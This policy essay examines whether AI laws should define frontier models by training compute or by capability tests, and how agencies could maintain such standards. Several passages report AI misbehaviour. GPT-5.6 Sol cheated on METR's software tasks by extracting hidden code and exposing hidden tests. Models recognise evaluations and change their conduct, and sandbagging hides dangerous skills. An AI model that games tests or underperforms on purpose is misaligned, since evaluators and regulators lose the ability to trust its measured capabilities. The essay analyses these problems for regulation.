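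## What goes wrong when a law depends on capability tests?

A company that gets a strange result from a capability test can rely on its experts' judgement instead. Under a law, a developer's duties start when its model reaches a set score, so test flaws that do little harm in a company's policy can determine which developers the law covers.

### Testing to find out whether you must test

If a law requires thorough safety testing for any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, a developer can't tell whether its model is covered until it has run roughly the tests the law requires. A firm answer might require a laboratory trial of up to 100,000 hours, so a startup with a harmless model could spend more on proving it is exempt than a large company spends on complying.

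Some developers would avoid testing their models so that they had no evidence the models qualify. A law that punished only knowing violations would reward them for this.

Circularity doesn't make such a law incoherent. People have to add up their income to find out whether they owe tax, and tax law still works. But adding up income takes little work, so the best reply to the objection is that most developers can also find out with little work whether the law covers them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how companies do this. They first compare a new model with one they have already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they judged safe enough to release, they can usually stop there. Otherwise they test for particular skills that an attacker would lack, and if the model has those, they may have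 people work through a simulated attack with and without its help.

The saving could be large. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations. If a full assessment cost $1 million and a comparison $5,000 (both invented figures), fully assessing all 324 would cost $324 million. Comparing all of them and fully assessing only the top 20 would cost about $22 million.

Comparing a model's scores with those of a reference model can miss a model that is mediocre overall but very good in one dangerous area. A safety margin would help somewhat. For example, a developer could be allowed to skip the full assessment only if its model scores well below the reference model. Outside testers could publish the reference scores so small developers don't have to produce their own. Compute cutoffs create little of this work, because a developer already knows the relevant figures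 from planning the training run.

### Duties with nothing to attach to

Testers need a trained model, so a capability definition cannot be used for duties that apply before or during training. It also does not cover how the company's own staff use the finished model before anyone has tested it.

For GPT-6 Astra, that last gap was 25 days, the time OpenAI took to go from suspecting that the model was at OpenAI's Critical level for cyber to concluding that it was. A law that applied only after that conclusion would have required nothing during those 25 days, although some work on the model continued. OpenAI did take precautions, but under its own policy.

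One answer is to base the duties on a forecast of the model's capabilities, as the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 did by referring to reasonable expectations. Heim and Koessler think such forecasts are probably still very unreliable, since forecasters disagree so much. A second answer is to test the model at set points during training. This is more promising, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may learn little from a benchmark if they run it on an early version they haven't yet fine-tuned. A high score is still informative at that stage, but a low score may only mean that the model hasn't learned to follow instructions.

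Testing models repeatedly during development and leaving a margin below the legal threshold would fix much of this. The law could impose security duties once an unfinished model comes within that margin, and require a full test before staff start using the model rather than before its release. Using outside testers wouldn't solve the timing problem, and waiting for them might make it worse.

The delay doesn't affect a duty to publish a report on release, but it considerably weakens a duty to guard against theft, because a thief who copies the parameters on the last day of training gets nearly the whole model. A compute cutoff avoids this problem because it can apply from the first day of training, as California's does.

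### One model, three scores

METR's 50% time horizon, like AISI's measure, expresses task length in human hours, but it requires the agent to succeed only 50% of the time rather than 80%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and the model cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. Suppose a law covered any model with a time horizon above 24 hours:

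| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Above a 24-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As failure (its standard method)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| **Discards the attempt** | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best models of its time. That judgment seems sensible, but no developer could have reached it from a statute that specified "24 hours".

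A law could specify how to score a model that cheats on a capability test. The natural rule is to count cheating as failure. But a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly would then be scored as unable to solve it, so the more a capable model cheats, the less likely the law is to cover it. Testers could instead close the loophole and run the task again, which is fairer but takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

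A margin would work better here. If the law covered any model whose 95% interval reached 24 hours, it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol whether METR used its standard method or discarded the cheating. But only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The intervals are wide because there are so few long tasks, so the margin would also cover models that are probably far below 24 hours.

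### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one step to the next. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much the harness can matter. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so it measures how well a model learns, not how dangerous it is.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between steps and condense the history when it gets long.

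| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum** | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| **High** | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| **None** | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the legal threshold were 80%, Astra would fall below it at every effort level with the standard harness and meet it at every effort level with the other. The higher scores also cost less to produce. People easily confuse scores from different harnesses. Reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison.

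ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard one allows fair comparisons between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A law about danger should give more weight to the second measurement, because an attacker can use those features too. But the law would then depend on the developer to provide good software, and the developer might prefer a low score.

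OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because the original scores seemed puzzlingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A company that wanted to stay below a legal capability threshold would have little reason to investigate low scores.

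Compute cutoffs have a milder version of this problem, since the total depends on which operations count and how the developer estimates them. A regulator can settle most of that with one set of counting rules, but can't specify the best harness the same way, because it changes with the model. The best remedy is probably to let outside testers try several harnesses and have them report the highest score.

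### Tests wear out

A legislature that wanted to name a respected test of programming skill in early 2026 might well have chosen SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its fix passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experts removed faulty problems from an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The hidden tests for one problem required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If a law had set its threshold at 85%, a model would have had great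 difficulty reaching it without having already seen the answers.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce from memory details of certain SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation too later in the year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete work. If the 30% figure is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one.

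Estimates of the share of faulty tasks vary. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post on a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. A law that adopted the benchmark on OpenAI's February advice would have relied on a faulty test.

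When a benchmark's answers leak into training data, its scores stop measuring the skill. Compute cutoffs also go out of date, because the relationship between 10^26 operations and danger has changed from 2023 to 2026, but they still measure the same quantity.

A safety margin does little about this because the errors can make scores too high or too low. Repeating a test with the same leaked questions is no better. The law needs new tests, and outside testers who keep the questions private until they stop using them. Whenever a test is replaced, testers have to work out which score on the new one matches the old pass mark. They could do this by running both tests on the same group of models while the old one still works. OpenAI also points out that AI makes faulty problems much easier to find, so checking a test before it takes legal effect may not be very expensive. Keeping the questions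 private does make it harder for developers to predict how their models will score.

### Models that recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested, may behave differently in tests than with real users. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The run included no safety training, so the rise seems to have come from capability training alone.

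Later work suggests that newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

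This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they consider whether they're being tested unprompted. Counting how often they mention being tested doesn't settle that either. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish tests from real use even when it doesn't say so.

Tests of conduct are already clearly less reliable because models can recognize them. Apollo Research found that when OpenAI's o3 reasoned about being in an evaluation, it took fewer covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on the test. A law that relied on testing whether a model would evade human control, one of the dangers in California's definition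 of catastrophic risk, would have the same problem.

Tests of skill are more robust. A model can't take over a simulated network just by behaving well, so recognising the test lowers its score only if it also underperforms deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research found some sandbagging in frontier models, but it also found that models often misidentified a test's purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) suggests that even basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging in current models. For now, evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem for a law about cyber or CBRN skills than the choice of harness. It could become a larger one, because a model that sandbagged well would look exactly like a weak model.

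Compute cutoffs avoid this problem completely, because a count of training operations doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Adding a safety margin to a capability threshold offers little protection, since a model that holds back can do so by any amount. Outside testers offer more protection if they can see the model's reasoning and internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Testing throughout training should also help, because an early version of the model may be less aware of being tested than the finished one. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for third-party evaluations of training runs to become a standard part of frontier AI safety.

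### A developer that gains from a low score

Until now, companies have mostly wanted their models to score well. If a high score brought legal duties, a company that tested its own model would have a reason to find it less capable. It could do this without lying, by choosing tests on which its model does poorly, using a plain harness, setting a low budget or stopping early. Heim and Koessler also warn that a company could design a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping the underlying skill. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts earlier research that supports this, showing that models can do worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance.

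The incentive gets stronger as judgement replaces formal tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical forum post, describes how Anthropic decided whether a model had reached its threshold for autonomous work. On one task the model achieved a 427-fold speedup, well past the 100-fold mark. According to the post, the decision then rested mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 employees. They were judging their own employer's product, though they probably knew the model better than anyone and may well have been right.

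The best reply is that a company has to sell its model, which gives it a reason not to understate what the model can do. If it tells customers that the model is the best at finding software flaws and tells the regulator that it is poor at cyberattacks, the regulator can ask how both can be true. This check is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody advertises that skill.

A developer can get a low score by choosing a favourable test, without changing its model, whereas staying under a compute cutoff usually means giving up some capability.

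Companies can reduce the problem by separating the people who test a model from those who build it, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Using outside testers is a stronger remedy if they are really independent. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's review and approval to publish its account. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law that relied on outside testers would have to let them publish, or at least report to the regulator, without the developer's approval.

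A wide margin would make small manipulations pointless. Repeated testing by the same developer would mostly repeat its choices.

### When a model improves after release

A test result describes a model with the tools available on the day of the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Later, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claimed a score of 99.95% for the same model with Strands' own harness. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor describing its own product. If it is right, the model went from far below an 80% threshold at release to far above it later, although Anthropic had changed nothing.

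Further training by other people can do the same. The final version of SB 1047 dealt with part of this by treating a fine-tuned model as newly covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This applied only if the original model was already covered, so a model that started below the threshold could be fine-tuned past it without ever coming under the bill.

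Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements with a safety buffer of about a factor of ten in compute, which would lower a cutoff of 10^26 to 10^25. A test-score cutoff could have a buffer too, but gains like the one Strands reports are too large for that to work. A buffer of 70 points would lower the 80% cutoff to 10%, which would cover many ordinary models.

Compute cutoffs share this weakness, and it is harder to correct. Testers can rerun a capability test after a user gives a model better tools, but recounting the model's training compute would not reveal any change. For a closed model, repeated testing works reasonably well. The developer or an outside tester could retest the model every few months, or whenever someone publishes a much better harness, and the developer could add safeguards or withdraw access if the model crossed the threshold.

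Once an open-weight model is released, the developer can't recall the copies, even if a retest finds dangerous capabilities. A law would therefore have to require testers to establish before release what the model could do after determined people had fine-tuned it and given it the best available tools. Testers can only try the methods they know about, which excludes a harness that someone writes six months later.

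## Who should set a capability standard, and how would it replace a compute figure?

A capability standard needs constant upkeep. Somebody has to choose the tests, decide how to score a model that cheats, and retire a benchmark once its answers leak. A legislature can't do that every few months, so a law that replaces a compute threshold with a capability standard has to give the job to an agency. The law also needs an interim definition to use while the agency prepares.

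### Replacing an interim figure

A law can handle the change with four provisions:

- an interim figure, such as 10^26 operations, so that developers know from the first day whether the law applies to them
- an instruction to a named agency to write a capability standard
- a deadline
- a rule for what applies if the agency misses the deadline

In his 2023 executive order, President Biden instructed the Commerce Department to define a "set of technical conditions" and set a compute figure to apply until it did. The department was free to choose any conditions, and it proposed to keep the compute figure.

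SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had all four provisions in a narrow form. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the bill gave the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2027 to set a new compute figure. If the agency missed that deadline, the figure of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency could have changed only the number of operations, so it could not have replaced compute with another kind of test.

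The rule for a missed deadline probably matters most, because it determines who benefits from delay:

| If the agency misses the deadline | Who benefits from delay |
|---|---|
| **The interim figure stays** | Developers of dangerous models below it |
| **The duties lapse** | Every developer the law covers |
| **The figure falls each year** | Anyone who wants the law to cover more models |

Suppose the figure fell to a third of its previous level each year, which matches a low estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. After two years it would be about 1.1 × 10^25, close to the European cutoff. The falling figure would give developers a reason to help the agency finish its work. But if the agency was late because it had no budget, the law would cover many harmless models.

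A clause with all four provisions might read:

> A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within 18 months, the Secretary of Commerce shall by regulation replace this definition with one based on a model's ability to help people carry out cyberattacks or make CBRN weapons. The Secretary may choose and change the tests, the pass marks and any compute figure used with them. Until the new definition takes effect, the 10^26 figure falls by two-thirds each year.

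### The supercomputer export limits

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers and defined them by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to make the first definition obsolete. According to *Legal Considerations*, the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers. MTOPS eventually stopped being a useful measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

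Officials could update an outdated figure by choosing a new one, but they needed a new definition when the measure itself became outdated. The same is true of training compute. An agency that can only adjust the 10^26 figure can deal with larger training runs, but it can't do much if compute becomes a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

American computer makers also had a commercial reason to complain when the export limit was too low. No company loses sales because a compute cutoff misses a dangerous model, so lawmakers may hear much less about that error.

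### How long a new rule takes

A federal agency normally changes a regulation through notice and comment. It publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule. It must then usually wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations*, it takes several months to several years to get from the start of the process to the final rule. For economically important rules, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

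If a rule took 18 months to write and another six to take effect, the largest training run would grow 25-fold over those two years at the fivefold yearly rate. The length of cyber task that models can complete, as measured by AISI, would grow about 34-fold if it kept doubling every 4.7 months. An agency could propose a pass mark that only one model meets and find that most new models meet it by the time the rule applies.

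An agency can go faster by skipping some or all of the steps for "good cause", for example if following them would be impracticable. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process or exempt a particular decision from it.

But public comment would be useful for a capability standard, because outsiders may find mistakes that the agency missed. Experts had checked SWE-bench Verified before its release, and it still contained serious faults. As a compromise, the agency could use the full process for the parts that should change slowly, such as which abilities count as dangerous and which tools testers compare the model with. It could then replace individual tests after a much shorter consultation.

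### Why the delegation must be explicit

Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a rule known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means and follow the agency only if its reasoning persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a case about electric motors. Federal law required efficiency standards for any "small electric motor" but didn't define the term precisely. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined it as a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule because it found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court could choose whichever of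 the two definitions it thought fitted the statute better.

"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small electric motor". If Congress used the phrase without expressly authorizing an agency to define it, a developer whose model narrowly met the agency's standard would have a good reason to sue. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would play "a commanding role" in questions about AI rules. According to *Legal Considerations*, she somewhat overstated the effect, because the decision doesn't stop an agency from defining a term when Congress has told it to.

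The instruction must also cover the kind of change the agency later makes. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in a 2022 case on power plant emissions, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a licensing law that lets Commerce set and update "technical conditions" for frontier models. In the example, Commerce uses a compute figure for ten years, then adds a capability test because a new kind of AI needs little compute. A court might find that Congress had never clearly approved this expansion. The sample clause avoids much of this risk by naming capability tests and pass marks.

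Very broad permission carries a different risk, because the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to make law. At present, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for violating the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only the details to agencies. If the Court adopted that view, it might strike down an instruction to define frontier models however the agency liked. Naming cyberattacks and CBRN weapons gives the agency some guidance. Congress could give more by choosing the baseline for measuring uplift, which varies between company policies.

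### Who decides under the federal proposals

Most recent federal proposals keep a compute figure. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in June and introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. Obernolte's office describes the bill as part of the same framework as the draft (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As of early September, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) was the bill's referral to two House committees.

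The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill, comes closest to replacing compute with a standard for weapons. Of these texts, only Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), already uses a capability threshold.

| Text | Models covered | Who can change the definition | Grounds for a change |
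|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | Those above a threshold for advanced cyber capabilities | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | Classified tests |
| **FRONTIER Act** | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, who can only raise the figure | Catastrophic risk, efficiency, costs and the effect on developers |
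| **Great American AI Act draft** | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Congress, which would have to renew the main requirements after three years | Not limited |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | Very large models from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Senate draft, September 2026** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
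| **2024 bill** | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or specialised in fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber | Congress, after recommendations from Commerce at least every two years | Dangerous capabilities, including chemical ones |

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to choose the compute figure that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. But the Under Secretary could only raise the figure, while better efficiency is mainly a reason to lower it, and couldn't replace it with a capability test. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, which outscored Grok 3 using less than 1% as much training compute, would stay outside the law even if tests showed that it was dangerous.

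This one-way power helps with Sacks's objection that a fixed cutoff will reach too many companies. The Under Secretary could also raise the revenue and spending levels that trigger heavier duties. A critic of the bill had worried about giving a regulator control over those levels, but raising them could only release companies from the duties.

The changes would probably be slow. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, use notice and comment to change them, and then wait at least 180 days. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for three other sets of regulations but none for revising the definition.

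Elsewhere, the bill relies on a judgement about danger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. But the power would apply only to frontier models, so the Secretary couldn't use it against a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

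The Great American AI Act draft would have put CAISI in charge. The Center would have received $100 million a year for three years for work that included developing testing methods, evaluating models and licensing outside auditors. It would also have reported to Congress each year on new capabilities that matter for national security. However, if developers gave CAISI information about their activities, the draft would have barred governments from using that information to regulate those activities. Governments might therefore have been unable to use a developer's own test results to bring its model under the law.

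Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft's transparency and audit requirements would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the 10^26 compute figure, but it would also let opponents end the requirements by blocking renewal.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI and gives most of its duties to the new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, points out that one line in the definitions creates the position. The bill authorises no funding for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts, and the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. According to the post, an unprepared office would struggle with the 180-day deadlines. Obernolte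 and Trahan could fix these gaps in a later version, but maintaining a capability standard would take considerably more staff than reviewing a compute figure every two years.

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's October draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model was foreseeably about to cause over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, which excludes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

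In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a law that would rely less on a precise definition. The Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to show that they were meeting a duty of care, meaning that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reposted Reuters report, couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws.

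A duty of care can work with a fairly broad definition, because the developer of a weak model should easily be able to show that its precautions are reasonable, provided Commerce doesn't ask for too much evidence. The proposal was also unlikely to be adopted, since President Trump said that month that existing powers were adequate.

### The NSA's classified threshold

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director sets the threshold but must first consult officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order does not define "advanced" cyber capabilities. Officials share test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers are not guaranteed to see them.

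The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyber skills, but a model that was mediocre at hacking would probably remain below the threshold even if it could help a novice make a pathogen.

The classification has modest consequences for now. Developers in the voluntary framework can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers stay out or officials set narrow criteria.

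Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline to share a model but can't decline the label. He said the NSA applies the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The label currently carries no duties, so his objection is mostly about principle, though the label might still affect how customers or investors see a company. The objection would be much stronger if Congress later attached legal duties to the label.

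### The June 2026 suspension

The federal government acted on a model's capabilities before its August 1 deadline for setting a threshold under Executive Order 14409. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. The Congressional Research Service refers to the suspension of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", but neither it nor CNA mentions a test score or written standard behind the decision.

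There were good reasons to worry about these models. Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, had taken over one of AISI's simulated company networks. But a developer with a similar model couldn't have told from the suspension whether its own model would be suspended next. GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, and without a standard nobody outside the government could say whether it should have been suspended too.

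The suspension also came four months after the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. The timing doesn't show that the two decisions were connected, but a published standard would have helped Anthropic challenge an unfair suspension or helped the government defend a fair one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the suspension and the conditions for lifting it. A suspension of nearly three weeks would fit within the bill's 45-day limit for a provisional order. Anthropic's draft would have required a judge's approval first, which would probably make a mistaken suspension less likely but might delay a necessary one.

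### Giving the job to CAISI

Two think tanks have proposed that Congress involve CAISI in defining frontier models by capability. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado says CAISI should write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. The definition would cover the capabilities behind the risks that frontier laws address. She argues that neither the 10^26 nor the 10^25 compute threshold has a strong technical basis. That is fair, but setting a pass mark on a capability test would also require some judgement.

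Sexton, writing for Third Way, proposes that the federal government designate models by capability in coordination with CAISI, drawing on an international network of AI safety institutes. He wants states to align their rules until Congress acts. He thinks only the federal government can maintain one standard for models that companies release across state and national borders.

CAISI has clear advantages because it already tests American and Chinese models, and its comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 is close to the work a standard would need. As a civilian body, it could also publish more than the NSA can. It could take evidence on cyberattacks from the NSA and on biological weapons from specialists elsewhere in government, and combine it in one standard.

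CAISI may not have enough staff or security, though. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes a pattern of neglect, including the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Much of CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. A developer might share less if CAISI's findings could bring its model under a law, so Congress would need to make access compulsory as well.

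Neither proposal includes an interim figure, a deadline, or a rule for what happens if a deadline is missed. Without these, an instruction to CAISI could leave the 10^26 threshold in place indefinitely.

### California's annual review

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definition of a frontier model each year but can only recommend changes, so the 10^26-operation threshold remains in force until the legislature passes a new law.

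This avoids disputes about how much power an agency has, and it leaves a politically important decision with elected representatives. But California took about a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. If the next change took as long, the department would have to publish another recommendation before the legislature had acted on the first.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, in which companies manage their risks and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims.

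That evidence should help the department decide whether the law covers harmless models. It will be less useful for finding dangerous models that the law misses, because their developers don't have to report anything. The department would need other sources, such as CAISI's tests of open-weight models.

A federal law could also make much of California's review irrelevant. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. If the federal definition missed a dangerous model, states could do little about it under their own frontier laws.

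### Keeping the tests secret

A secret test is harder to game, because a developer that wants to avoid legal duties can't train its model to fail or refuse questions the developer hasn't seen. In biology tests, secrecy also keeps useful details from attackers.

But secrecy also hides mistakes and unfair decisions. A developer that can't see any part of the test can't predict whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the agency treats companies equally. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the NSA's benchmark on these grounds. If Congress attached duties to a fully classified benchmark, notice and comment would also lose most of its value, because the public would have nothing specific to comment on.

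The agency could publish the standard and keep the questions secret. For a cyber test, it could disclose:

- the type of network and how well defended it is
- the tools and the number of tokens available for each attempt
- the number of attempts and the pass mark
- how testers score cheating and runs that break down

The agency would keep the specific flaws and the route through the network confidential until it retired the test. Developers could build a similar network to get a decent idea of how their models would do. The agency could let a developer inspect its own model's attempts under a confidentiality agreement, and give security-cleared outside experts access to the whole test.

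The body that sets the standard would probably have to publish less about biological weapons. It could still state the level of help that counts, the baseline and who reviewed the results, without listing individual laboratory steps.

### Using the companies' expertise

An agency needs the companies' help to write a good standard. The companies have the most experience getting the best performance from their models, and they often see new abilities first. OpenAI, for instance, had evidence about GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills before any outside tester could have.

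AI companies also have a lot to gain from how a standard is worded. A company could argue for a pass mark just above its own model's score, or for a baseline that includes its rivals' tools. Either might sound like a neutral technical suggestion. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The article criticises the company's draft bill for setting such a high bar for government action and for potentially overriding stronger state laws.

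Mother Jones goes too far in concluding that the government couldn't regulate a model below that bar. According to Baker Botts, covered developers would still have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But the concern about influence is reasonable, since the company would be helping to write the rules for its own products.

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. Under this approach, the agency could still consult companies, as Maldonado proposes, as long as it makes the final decision.

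Money can weaken that independence. The Great American AI Act draft would have let CAISI charge large frontier developers fees. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator would still want the company to hire it again. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed evaluators to show that they are independent of the industry and disclose their funding.

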